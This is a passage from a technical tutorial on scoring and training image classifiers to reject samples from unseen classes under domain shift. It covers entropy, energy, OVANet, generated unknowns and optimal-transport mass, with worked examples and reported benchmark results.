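All the scores give the same order here. They always do with two known classes, but they can disagree with three or more. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence. In *Learning to Detect Open Classes for Universal Domain Adaptation*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2020) call the first obviously more uncertain. The margin gives the same order, since it is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Normalised entropy gives the opposite order, with 0.63 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Entropy is probably better for finding elephants, because a tie between cat and dog that rules out horse could easily come from a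 badly drawn cat.

The number of classes also affects what a given entropy means. *COCA* (2023), a method for universal adaptation, flags a sample as unknown if its normalised entropy is at least 0.55 on every dataset. With three known classes, an even split between two of them has a normalised entropy of 0.63, so the rule flags it. In the universal split of DomainNet, a large image collection, the source has 200 classes, and the same even split has a normalised entropy of only 0.13. An even split there would have to cover about 19 classes before the rule flagged it.

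### What softmax discards

Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so a sketch with logits (4, 1, 0) and another with logits (0, −3, −4) have the same confidence, margin and entropy. But the second sketch has weaker evidence for every class, and an elephant might well produce logits like the second sketch's.

The largest logit separates the two, at 4 against 0. So does the *energy score*, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for confidence:

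$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(l_j).$$

Lower energy means a more familiar sample. The energy is −4.07 for the logits (4, 1, 0) and −0.07 for (0, −3, −4), but the confidence is the same for both. The logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit, and −4.07 + 4 and −0.07 + 0 are both −0.07. Familiar samples tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.00 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

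Training tends to lower the energy of familiar samples. Each step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others by the same total amount. For example, moving from (0, 0, 0) to (3, −1.5, −1.5) lowers the energy from −1.10 to −3.02. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it would be equally low for (0, −4.5, −4.5), whose energy is −0.02. The overall level of the logits is a by-product of how the network learns, and it isn't guaranteed to be lower for elephants.

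Unlike entropy, energy also doesn't measure how evenly the probability is spread across classes. A sketch with logits (3, 3, 3) has completely even probabilities, but its energy of −4.10 is slightly lower than that of (4, 1, 0), so by energy it looks a little more familiar.

Energy has a mixed record even without covariate shift. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six outside datasets, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. On average, the threshold accepted 51% of the outside images when the score was confidence and 33% when it was energy. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 with energy, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers.

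### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also give one class a probability near 1 for an input unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

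When an input is multiplied by a growing factor $t$, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are finite in number and convex. From that point, each logit changes at a constant rate in $t$. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin, so confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same linear function in any region.

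Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are $0.5t$, $0.4t$ and $0.3t$. The confidence is 0.37 at $t=1$, 0.67 at $t=10$ and 0.99 at $t=50$, although the input has only moved further from the photographs. Energy does no better, because at $t=50$ it is about −25, which would mark the input as extremely familiar.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note, because pixel values have a fixed range. Their measurements on real images matter more for the toy shop. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and averaged its confidence on several sets of test images:

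| Test images | Mean confidence | AUROC of confidence | Accepted when 95% of CIFAR-10 is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | – | 95% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 72% |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.83 | 82% |

An even prediction over ten classes would have a confidence of 0.1, but confidence on unfamiliar images was much higher, even when they were pure noise. Ranking images by confidence is still useful, but a threshold that keeps nearly all the known images also accepts most of the unfamiliar ones. The problem is worse when unfamiliar images resemble the training images. A network trained on handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.82 on handwritten letters.

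Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. The loss falls when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability on labelled photographs, but it does not constrain the output on other inputs. Other training methods add such a constraint, so that the classifier learns to reject some inputs.

### Low confidence on shifted known classes

Covariate shift causes the opposite error. The last layer of a typical network computes each class's logit as the dot product of the feature vector and the class's weight vector (plus a constant in some networks). The dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A sketch of a cat may only weakly activate the features that the network learned from photographs, so its feature vector may be shorter.

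Halving the vector's length without changing its direction would turn the logits (4, 1, 0) into (2, 0.5, 0). The classifier would still correctly label the sketch a cat, but its confidence would fall from 0.94 to 0.74 and its normalised entropy would rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so *COCA*'s rule would flag the sketch as unknown. Switching to energy would not avoid the problem, because the energy would also rise, from −4.07 to −2.31.

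Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how well these scores work when the known classes have shifted. Their known samples came from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, TinyImageNet-C and ImageNet-C, which add noise, blur, snow and other corruptions to standard datasets. They used the highest severity. The unseen samples were images of house numbers for the two CIFAR datasets and images from ImageNet-O, a test set for outlier detection, for the other two. These had the same corruptions as the known samples, so corruption alone could not distinguish the two groups.

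For entropy and energy, Zhao and colleagues tried every possible threshold and kept the one that correctly sorted the most samples into known and unseen classes. Choosing a threshold this way requires the true labels, so the result is an upper limit on the accuracy of any single threshold on that score. They also tested detectors that split the samples into two groups without labels, using k-means clustering or a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. The table gives the percentage of samples sorted correctly.

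| Detector | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, best threshold | 76.0 | 70.2 | 59.9 | 67.1 |
| Energy, best threshold | 75.4 | 68.8 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| Entropy, k-means | 70.2 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Energy, k-means | 73.9 | 65.9 | 56.8 | 55.0 |
| Gaussian mixture | 74.7 | 70.7 | 59.2 | 55.4 |

These results are poor. The main experiments used batches of 100 known and 100 unseen samples, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate. On TinyImageNet-C, the best entropy threshold is only ten percentage points better than that. The ImageNet-C result is harder to judge because its batches had 64 images, so they cannot have contained 100 of each. If two thirds of the images were known, flagging nothing would be about 67% accurate.

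Energy has also lost its advantage over the softmax scores, and it beats entropy only on TinyImageNet-C, by 0.6 points. Zhao and colleagues inspected individual mistakes under the best entropy threshold and found that many were visibly corrupted images of known classes that the detector had flagged as unseen.

Without adaptation, detection was worse on the datasets where classification was worse. The classifier labelled 82% of the known samples correctly on CIFAR-10-C, 53% on CIFAR-100-C and 22% on TinyImageNet-C, and the AUROC for detecting unseen samples was 0.78, 0.61 and 0.54 respectively. A classifier that can barely recognise known classes in the target is a poor detector of new ones, so some adaptation is needed before the scores are useful. However, adapting on a bad split has its own risks, which Zhao and colleagues try to reduce with a different training loss.

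### What temperature scaling can repair

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that its predictions are right for 80% of the samples with a confidence of 0.8. Temperature scaling is a simple way to calibrate an overconfident network. It divides all the logits by a number $T$, fitted on held-out labelled data, before softmax. With $T=2$, the logits (4, 1, 0) become (2, 0.5, 0) and the confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.74.

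This can make a confidence threshold mean what it appears to mean, at least on data like the held-out set, but held-out photographs are a poor substitute for sketches. Fu and colleagues decided against temperature scaling because it would need a labelled validation set from the target. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) avoids this requirement by estimating the accuracy on the target. Unseen classes complicate that approach too. If 20% of the sketches show elephants, a three-class classifier cannot label more than 80% correctly. Fitting $T$ to that accuracy would lower the confidence on cats as well as elephants.

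Calibration may not help to rank the sketches either. The same $T$ applies to every sample, so (4, 1, 0) and (0, −3, −4) have identical probabilities at any temperature. With two known classes, the ranking by confidence never changes at all. With three or more it can change, and not necessarily for the better:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.50 | 0.42 |
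| (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.39 |

When $T$ is very large, confidence is approximately $\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + \frac{l_{\max}-\bar l}{T}\right)$, where $\bar l$ is the mean logit. The ranking then depends only on how far the largest logit lies above the mean. This score may work better than ordinary confidence on some data, but it still discards the overall level of the logits.

Temperature scaling also does not fix high confidence far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues point out. In the earlier example with logits $0.5t$, $0.4t$ and $0.3t$, the confidence still reaches 0.99 with $T=10$, but at $t=500$ instead of $t=50$.

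### Adding a domain discriminator

If the classifier's output is not enough, the engineer can add information from elsewhere. You and colleagues combine entropy with a domain discriminator in their Universal Adaptation Network (UAN). For a target sample, the weight is

$$w(x) = d(x) - \frac{H(x)}{\log k},$$

where $d(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ comes from the source. A high weight suggests a known class. Suppose a sketched cat and a sketched elephant both have logits (2, 1, 0), and hence a normalised entropy of 0.76. If the discriminator gives the cat 0.40 and the elephant 0.10, their weights are −0.36 and −0.66, and the tie is broken in the right direction.

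That depends on the discriminator scoring the cat sketch as more similar to the photographs than the elephant sketch is. If pencil lines alone are enough to tell sketches from photographs, training gives the discriminator no incentive to score the two differently. Both sketches might then get 0.01, and the weight would rank them in the same order as entropy does. In *Adversarial Network with Multiple Classifiers for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, Shermin, Lu and colleagues (2020) make the related criticism that UAN's measure of domain similarity ignores class labels. Their weights come from additional classifiers and also reflect how closely a sample resembles each known class.

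Fu and colleagues object that the discriminator is usually overconfident, because the domain labels it learns from are too easy to predict. When they added it to their own score, the average *H-score* on Office rose from 73.14 to 73.15. The H-score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known classes and the rate at which the method rejects samples from unseen classes. This result is weak support for the discriminator, though it had to improve on a score that already combined several measures.

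### Combining entropy, confidence and consistency

That score is part of a method called Calibrated Multiple Uncertainties (CMU). It uses five extra classifiers on top of the same features, each with a different random start and differently altered training images. For each target sample, it computes the following quantities:

$$\bar H = \frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5} H(p^{(i)}), \qquad \bar c = \frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5} \max_j p^{(i)}_j, \qquad V = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\operatorname{Var}_i\big(p^{(i)}_j\big).$$

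Here $p^{(i)}$ is the prediction of classifier $i$, and $V$ measures how much the classifiers disagree. Fu and colleagues call $V$ "consistency", although a low value means the classifiers are consistent. They rescale $\bar H$ and $V$ to between 0 and 1, then average $1-\bar H$, $1-V$ and $\bar c$. They classify samples with a low average as unknown.

Fu and colleagues added confidence because entropy changes little between nearly even predictions. In the example with logits (1.2, 1.0, 0.8), the normalised entropy is 0.99, almost the same as for a completely even prediction, while the confidence is 0.40 instead of 0.33. When there are many classes, entropy also differs little between sharp predictions, as with the two-way split on DomainNet. Confidence distinguishes these cases better, but in the middle of its range, very different predictions can have the same largest probability.

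Confidence and entropy don't help when a classifier is confident and wrong, so the score also includes disagreement between classifiers. Suppose one classifier gives an elephant the probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) and another gives it (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The average confidence is 0.90 and the average normalised entropy is only 0.36, so both suggest a known class. (An ordinary ensemble would average the probabilities first, giving a normalised entropy of 0.78.) The disagreement $V$ is 0.12 here and would be 0 if the classifiers agreed.

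An ablation on Office shows how much each part contributes. It uses the same numbers of shared and private classes as Panareda Busto and Gall's experiments and averages the H-scores over the six pairs of domains.

| Score | H-score |
|---|---|
| Entropy, confidence and disagreement | 73.1 |
| Without confidence | 72.5 |
| Without disagreement | 72.2 |
| Without entropy | 69.8 |
| Entropy alone | 69.7 |
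| Confidence alone | 68.5 |
| Disagreement alone | 68.1 |
| Single classifier for entropy and confidence | 69.5 |
| UAN | 63.5 |

Combining the measures helps, but most of the improvement seems to come from entropy and the use of several classifiers. Removing confidence or disagreement lowers the result by less than one point, and Fu and colleagues report that results vary by about ±0.9 between runs on a typical pair of domains. The method also uses the score to weight samples during adaptation, so the differences in the table reflect the quality of training as well as detection.

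Several classifiers can still make the same mistake, especially because they use the same features. CMU labelled a telephone as a calculator, a monitor as a computer and a soda can as a bottle. Fu and colleagues consider such images nearly impossible even for people to tell apart, though this seems doubtful for the telephone. All five classifiers would probably also label an elephant as a horse if its features closely matched those of a horse.

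### Tempering confidence with distance

Distances between features offer another source of information. Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Joint Distribution Optimal Transport for Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series*, use them to lower the confidence of samples that are not clearly close to one known class. For each class $j$, they find the distance $d_j$ from the target sample to the nearest stored source sample of that class. They then multiply the logits by a softmax of the negative distances and apply softmax again:

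$$p' = \operatorname{softmax}\big(l \odot \operatorname{softmax}(-d)\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The new score is the largest entry of $p'$. For logits (4, 1, 0), the results depend on the distances as follows:

| Distances to cat, dog and horse | Softmax of negative distances | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 3) | (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) | 0.92 |
| (9, 9, 9) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.61 |
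| (10, 12, 12) | (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) | 0.92 |

The score works as intended for a sample equally far from all the classes, whose confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.61. But the sample in the last row, which is far from every class and only slightly closer to cat, still has a confidence of 0.92. The inner softmax depends only on differences between distances, so it discards the overall distance, just as the ordinary softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

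The engineer could use the distance to the nearest source samples directly as the score. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists this as a standard score. It would preserve the overall distance, but that distance depends on drawing style as well as class.

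## Train the classifier so that it can refuse

All the scores so far come from a classifier that has to divide a total probability of one among cat, dog and horse. The engineer can instead give the classifier an extra output for unseen classes, or a separate yes-or-no output for each known class. Either design works better with examples of what to reject. The photographs include no such examples, so some methods generate them or take them from the sketches.

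### An extra output for unseen classes

Saito and colleagues add a logit for "unknown", so softmax divides the probability among $k+1$ options. Training on the photographs can only keep this output low, so the method also trains it on the unlabelled sketches. On the sketches, the feature extractor, which turns an image into a feature vector, and the classifier, which turns that vector into probabilities, have opposite objectives.

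Let $q$ be the predicted probability that a sketch is unknown. The loss on the sketch is

$$L_{adv} = -t\log q - (1-t)\log(1-q), \qquad t = 0.5.$$

Both parts minimise the usual classification loss $L_s$ on the photographs. On the sketches, the classifier minimises $L_{adv}$ and the feature extractor maximises it:

$$\text{classifier: } \min\; L_s + L_{adv}, \qquad \text{feature extractor: } \min\; L_s - L_{adv}.$$

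$L_{adv}$ is 0.69 at $q=0.5$, 1.20 at $q=0.1$ or $0.9$, and 2.31 at $q=0.01$ or $0.99$. The classifier lowers it by moving $q$ towards 0.5, and the extractor raises it by moving $q$ away from 0.5. The derivative of $L_{adv}$ with respect to $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ is $q-t$, so the extractor's update raises $q$ for a sketch with $q=0.55$ and lowers it for a sketch with $q=0.45$.

$L_{adv}$ is symmetric about $q = 0.5$, so it has the same value whether the sketched cats end up near 0 and the sketched elephants near 1, or the reverse. Training on the photographs should determine which happens. $L_s$ keeps $q$ low for photographed cats, and so also for sketches with similar features. The extractor then moves those sketches even closer to the photographs. Fewer photographs have features similar to those of the sketched elephants, so the classifier can raise $q$ for these sketches to about 0.5, and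 the extractor can push it higher.

With $t=1$, the extractor could increase the loss only by lowering $q$, so it would pull every sketch, including the elephants, towards the photographs. When Saito and colleagues raised $t$, the network classified more target samples as unknown, but average accuracy fell.

At test time, the classifier predicts the class with the largest of the $k+1$ probabilities, so the threshold that $q$, the probability of "unknown", must exceed for rejection varies between samples. If the known logits are (2, 1, 0), the classifier rejects the sample when the "unknown" logit exceeds 2, which corresponds to $q > 0.40$. If they are (4, 1, 0), $q$ must exceed 0.48.

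The results are from 2018 and come from older image networks, AlexNet and VGG. On Office with AlexNet, the method averaged 80.4% accuracy over the ten known classes and the unknown class. Panareda Busto and Gall's method averaged 75.0% without source images of unknown classes and 82.9% with them. VisDA is a harder test, with rendered 3D models as the source and photographs as the target. The known classes were six kinds of vehicle, and the unseen classes, such as horses, knives and plants, were mostly unlike them. With VGG, the method rejected 89.7% of the unseen samples but recognised only 61.1% of the known ones. It still classified some horses and people as motorcycles, probably because photographs of motorcycles often include people.

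A large gap between the domains also reduces accuracy. With the digits 0 to 4 known and 5 to 9 unseen, the method recognised 91.2% of the known digits when it adapted from one set of handwritten digits (USPS) to another (MNIST), but only 59.1% when it adapted from house numbers to MNIST.

The clearest example of training that settles on the wrong side comes from a test on house numbers alone, without any domain shift. The extra output rejected only 19.2% of the unseen digits. Saito and colleagues then trained an open-set support vector machine, a separate classifier with its own rejection rule, on the same features. It rejected 93.1%, and accuracy on the known digits rose from 82.9% to 86.1%. The features had separated known from unseen digits well, but the extra output put most of the unseen digits on the wrong side of the boundary. If an extra output gives poor results, it is therefore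 worth trying another detector on the same features before retraining the whole network.

### A yes-or-no output for each class

*OVANet* (Saito and Saenko, 2021) keeps the ordinary softmax classifier and adds a binary classifier for each known class. The binary classifier for class $j$ outputs the probability $o_j$ that the sample belongs to that class rather than to anything else. These probabilities do not have to add up to one, so they can all be low for a sample from an unseen class, such as an elephant.

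For a photograph of class $y$, the loss is

$$L_{ova} = -\log o_y - \min_{j\neq y}\log(1-o_j).$$

The second term uses only the wrong class with the highest output, the *hardest negative*. If a photographed cat has outputs of 0.8 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.05 for horse, the loss is $-\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 = 0.73$, and the photo does not update the horse classifier. Saito and Saenko explain that if the cat classifier is trained on turtles very often, its boundary may settle halfway between cats and turtles, where it accepts far too many images as cats. Training on dogs moves the boundary closer to the cats because dogs look more like cats than turtles do.

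In an experiment on DomainNet, with real photographs as the source and paintings as the target, using the hardest negative raised the rate of rejecting unseen samples from 11.3% to 74.4% and the H-score from 18.4 to 51.9. AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.68, so the ranking of the samples hardly improved. Almost all of the gain therefore came from outputs better suited to the fixed threshold of 0.5.

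The yes-or-no outputs have learned only from photographs, so the method adapts them by minimising their average entropy on the sketches:

$$L_{ent} = -\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[o_j\log o_j + (1-o_j)\log(1-o_j)\big].$$

This moves an output of 0.6 towards 1 and an output of 0.4 towards 0. Minimising softmax entropy would push an elephant towards some known class, but here all three outputs can move towards 0. The risk is that a sketched cat that starts at 0.4 also moves towards rejection. Training this way still helped on average, raising the H-score on Office from 77.9 to 86.5.

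At test time, softmax first picks the most likely known class. The method then accepts the sample if that class's yes-or-no output is at least 0.5. Here is how it would handle an elephant with a trunk like a horse's neck:

| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Yes-or-no output | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Softmax picks horse, but the horse classifier gives only a 0.20 probability that the sketch shows a horse, so the method rejects the sketch. It would still reject the sketch if the dog classifier gave 0.70, because it uses only the output for the class that softmax picked.

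In 2021, OVANet had the best average H-score on four benchmarks for universal adaptation. It scored 86.5 on Office, against 84.8 for the best earlier method, and 53.1 on VisDA, against 43.0. Its lead was below two points on DomainNet and on Office-Home, a collection of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles.

OVANet assumes that the gap between a known class and its nearest known neighbour is a good guide to where unseen classes begin. A toy donkey would violate this assumption, since it is closer to the horses than the dogs are. With only three known classes, the horse classifier can separate horses from the other classes without a tight boundary. More known classes can help. Saito and Saenko found that, before adaptation to the target, the rejection rate rose or stayed the same as they added known classes. OVANet still rejected 63.1% of the unseen samples in a test with 300 known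 and 255 unseen bird species, many of which presumably look alike, but that test had no domain shift.

### Elephants and badly drawn horses

A badly drawn horse could also get 0.90 from softmax and 0.20 from the horse classifier. Newer methods in this family treat such samples differently. *E-MLNet* (Santos, Almeida and Almeida, 2025) builds on MLNet, a 2024 extension of OVANet. MLNet averages the features of a photograph and a sketch with random weights, and trains the yes-or-no output of the photograph's class to reject the mixture. The sketch may show the same class, in which case the output is trained to reject a mixture of two samples from its own class. If 80% of the sketches show cats, dogs and horses in equal numbers, 27% of the mixtures with a cat photograph contain two cats.

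MLNet adds a consistency term, $-\frac1k\sum_j p_j o_j$, to keep the classifier from rejecting too many known samples. The term raises each class's yes-or-no output in proportion to that class's softmax probability. E-MLNet also multiplies each class's entropy term by its softmax probability, so the horse output gets most of the weight in the example.

The consistency term pushes the output of 0.20 up and the entropy term pushes it down. With the weights that Santos and colleagues use on most datasets (0.16 for consistency and 0.1 for entropy), the two cancel at $o_j = 0.17$, where $0.1\log\frac{1-o_j}{o_j} = 0.16$. Above that point the consistency term is stronger, so these two terms alone move an output of 0.20 towards acceptance, whether the sketch shows an elephant or a horse. On VisDA, where the consistency weight is twice as large, they cancel at 0.04.

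The table gives average H-scores for the open-set setting, as Santos and colleagues report them. ImageCLEF has 12 classes from four photo collections.

| Method | Office | Office-Home | VisDA | ImageCLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVANet | 91.6 | 64.1 | 61.6 | 71.7 |
| MLNet | 92.8 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 76.1 |
| E-MLNet | 93.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 77.4 |
| Best method without yes-or-no outputs | 89.5 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.3 |

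The extensions improve on OVANet, but other methods score about five points higher on Office-Home and VisDA. On ImageCLEF, the 2018 method with the extra output scored 71.5, almost the same as OVANet. Santos and colleagues warn that E-MLNet depends on the softmax classifier. If a severe shift makes the softmax classifier label a sketched cat as a dog, the entropy term will mostly adjust the dog output.

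### Generated examples of unseen classes

Baktashmotlagh, Chen and Salzmann (2022), in *Learning to Generate the Unknowns*, try to fill the gap in the source data. A generator network turns random numbers into images. During training, the classifier must assign these images to an extra "unknown" class, and the features of the photographs and generated images together must have the same distribution as the target features. If this works, the elephants have a counterpart in the source, and the engineer can use a closed-set method with $k+1$ classes.

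In principle, the proportions of unseen and generated images matter. If elephants make up 20% of the target and generated images make up 10% of the augmented source, a perfect match would place half of the elephants among the photographs. In practice, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues found that their method, without retuning, beat two others by a large margin as they varied the unseen share from 25% to 90%.

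Their 2022 results are good on average but weaker on unseen classes. On Syn2Real-O, which has 12 known classes and 69 unseen ones, their generator had the highest accuracy averaged over the known classes and the unknown class, at 58.7% against 56.9% for the runner-up. It recognised 59.4% of the known samples but rejected only 50.9% of the unseen ones, while the extra-output method of Saito and colleagues recognised 47.7% and rejected 79.3%. The older method therefore has the higher H-score, about 60 against 55 for the generator.

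The generated images do not look like the real unseen objects, although their features are close. Baktashmotlagh and colleagues attribute the low rejection rate to the generated images missing parts of the real unseen distribution. Learned images still work much better than arbitrary ones, since replacing them with random noise reduced the rejection rate to 20.9%. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) argues more broadly that generated unknowns are often poor and unrealistic, and so help less on complex datasets. Saito and Saenko add that tuning a generator requires labelled target samples, which the engineer does not have.

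Crude examples may be enough for some tasks. *In defense of the two-stage framework for open-set domain adaptive semantic segmentation* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies street scenes in which a network must label every pixel. A simple method gives the network an extra output, labels low-confidence target pixels "unknown", and trains the network further on those labels. Early in training, many of these pixels belong to known classes, so the network learns to reject them. It also underfits the real unknowns, because their labels are noisy while those of the known classes are accurate.

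Ren and colleagues draw random polygons in random colours on the source images and train the extra output to label them "unknown". They then use this network to find unknown regions in the target images, paste those regions into source images, and train again with $k+1$ classes. In adaptation from computer-generated to real street images, the complete method improved on the previous best H-score by 3.85 points with one source dataset and 18.64 with another. This gain cannot be attributed to the polygons alone, because the second stage uses real target regions. They also acknowledge that polygons cannot fully represent real unknowns.

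### Likely unknowns from the target

The sketches already include real elephants, so the engineer could train on the ones the classifier rejects most confidently. *Tightening Classification Boundaries in Open Set Domain Adaptation through Unknown Exploitation* (Silva, Sebe and Almeida, 2023) did this with OVANet and reported H-score gains of up to 1.3 points on Office and 4.7 on Office-Home. *Beyond the Known* (Alvarenga e Silva, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiments. Partway through training, its method selects target samples with $1-o_j$ above 0.9, where $j$ is the class picked by softmax. It then trains all the yes-or-no outputs to be low on these samples, on altered copies, or on images that a generator derives from them.

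| Training examples | Office-Home: H-score / known / unseen | VisDA: H-score / known / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None (OVANet) | 63.7 / 61.8 / 69.4 | 60.9 / 52.0 / 73.3 |
| Selected samples | 64.5 / 60.1 / 73.2 | 59.4 / 50.5 / 72.2 |
| Altered copies | 64.2 / 60.5 / 72.1 | 60.1 / 50.7 / 74.7 |
| Generated images | 63.7 / 61.2 / 70.6 | 59.7 / 48.4 / 78.2 |
| Generated images, improved version | 63.0 / 55.9 / 76.4 | 61.0 / 53.7 / 70.7 |

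The gains are small. In most results, the method rejects more samples from unseen classes but recognises fewer from known classes. The selected samples worked best on Office-Home and on Office, where they raised the H-score from 91.2 to 92.0. This suggests that a generator adds little when real samples from unseen classes are available. Alvarenga e Silva and colleagues describe the generator's images as "not meaningful at all".

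The selection may also explain the limited gains. The selected elephants are ones the classifier already rejects with high confidence, so they provide little information about elephants that look like horses. If the selection includes a badly drawn horse, training makes the error worse.

### Lowering confidence between the training images

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport to decide where to create examples. Its method is for out-of-distribution detection, so it uses no target data. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, first turns each training image into a vector $y_i$. The method then transports a continuous distribution, such as a uniform one, to these vectors. Each $y_i$ receives the mass from one cell of the continuous space. A point $z$ lies in the cell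 of the vector with the highest score $y_i^{\top}z + h_i$, and the algorithm adjusts the offsets $h_i$ until each cell holds the same mass.

The destination jumps from $y_i$ to $y_j$ at the boundary between two cells. Tang and colleagues measure the jump by the angle between $y_i$ and $y_j$ and keep the 10% of boundaries with the largest angles. Suppose photographs of a cat, a dog and a horse have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The angle is 37° between cat and dog, 53° between dog and horse, and 90° between cat and horse. If the cat and horse cells touch, their boundary ranks first.

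To create an example there, the method draws a random point and weights the two vectors by its inverse distances to the centres of their cells. If the distances are 1 and 3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives the mixture (0.75, 0.25). The autoencoder turns this mixture into an image that is mostly cat with traces of horse.

Half of each training batch consists of such images, and the loss on them is $-\frac1k\sum_j\log p_j$ (the paper's formula lacks the minus sign). With three classes, an even prediction has a loss of 1.10 and the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has a loss of 2.03, so training spreads the probability across the classes. The table shows the effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

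| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence on them, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.84 → 0.13 | 0.913 → 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.86 → 0.65 | 0.884 → 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.48 → 0.09 | 0.842 → 0.980 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.786 → 0.741 |

The method works very well on house numbers, which look nothing like the training images. But when the unfamiliar images are also small photographs of animals and objects, detection gets slightly worse. In the second row, AUROC falls even though confidence on these images drops by 21 percentage points, so lower confidence alone does not mean better detection. The error on known classes also rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100, although Tang and colleagues say the method does not sacrifice accuracy.

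*The Finer the Better* (2025) aims more directly at unseen classes that resemble known ones. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make images that look like a known class overall but differ in local details. The method prompts the generator for an unknown class in the style of the source and lists the known classes as things to avoid. A horse with the wrong head would be a more useful negative example for the horse classifier than a coloured polygon. The method is for domain generalisation, where the model has no target data, so it cannot compare the generated images with the sketches.

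The same lack of target data makes Tang and colleagues' method risky for the toy shop. In one test, they count corrupted CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution, although the images still show the known classes, and report a drop in mean confidence from 0.93 to 0.71 as a success. The equivalent for the toy shop would be lower confidence on every pencil sketch, including those of cats.

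## Score target samples by the transport mass they receive

A coupling between photographs and sketches uses the target data from the start and needs no output for unseen classes. If the photographs send a sketch very little mass, it may belong to an unseen class. The score is the sketch's *received mass*, the sum of its column in the coupling:

$$r_j = \sum_i P_{ij}.$$

Balanced transport makes this score useless, because it fixes $r_j = b_j$ in advance for cats and elephants alike.

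Training a network on such a coupling can also do harm. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Partial Optimal Transport for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, tested DeepJDOT, which aligns the two domains with ordinary transport. In adaptation from house numbers to MNIST, it recognised 71.6% of the known digits but only 9.2% of the unseen ones. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar failure in the opposite case, where the target lacks one of the source classes. Balanced transport made the classifier worse than it was before adaptation, and an unbalanced version was more robust.

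The engineer therefore has to loosen the target constraint by dropping it, replacing it with a penalty, or transporting only part of the mass.

### Free target masses

Kechaou and colleagues drop the constraint. Each photograph must still send out all its mass, but a sketch may receive any amount. With $\eta$ as the strength of the entropic regularisation, the problem is

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\; \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} + \eta\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i.$$

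The solution has the usual Sinkhorn form, $P_{ij} = e^{f_i}K_{ij}e^{g_j}$ with $K_{ij} = \exp(-C_{ij}/\eta)$. The columns need no correction here, and the paper's Lemma 1 shows that every $g_j$ equals −1. Lemma 2 then gives

$$f_i = \log a_i - \log\sum_l K_{il}e^{g_l}.$$

Substituting this into $P_{ij}$ cancels the common factor $e^{-1}$ and leaves

$$P_{ij} = a_i\,\frac{\exp(-C_{ij}/\eta)}{\sum_l \exp(-C_{il}/\eta)}.$$

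Each source sample thus splits its mass among the target samples according to a softmax of the negative cost divided by $\eta$. Kechaou and colleagues find the coupling with a Sinkhorn-style loop, but this formula gives it in a single step.

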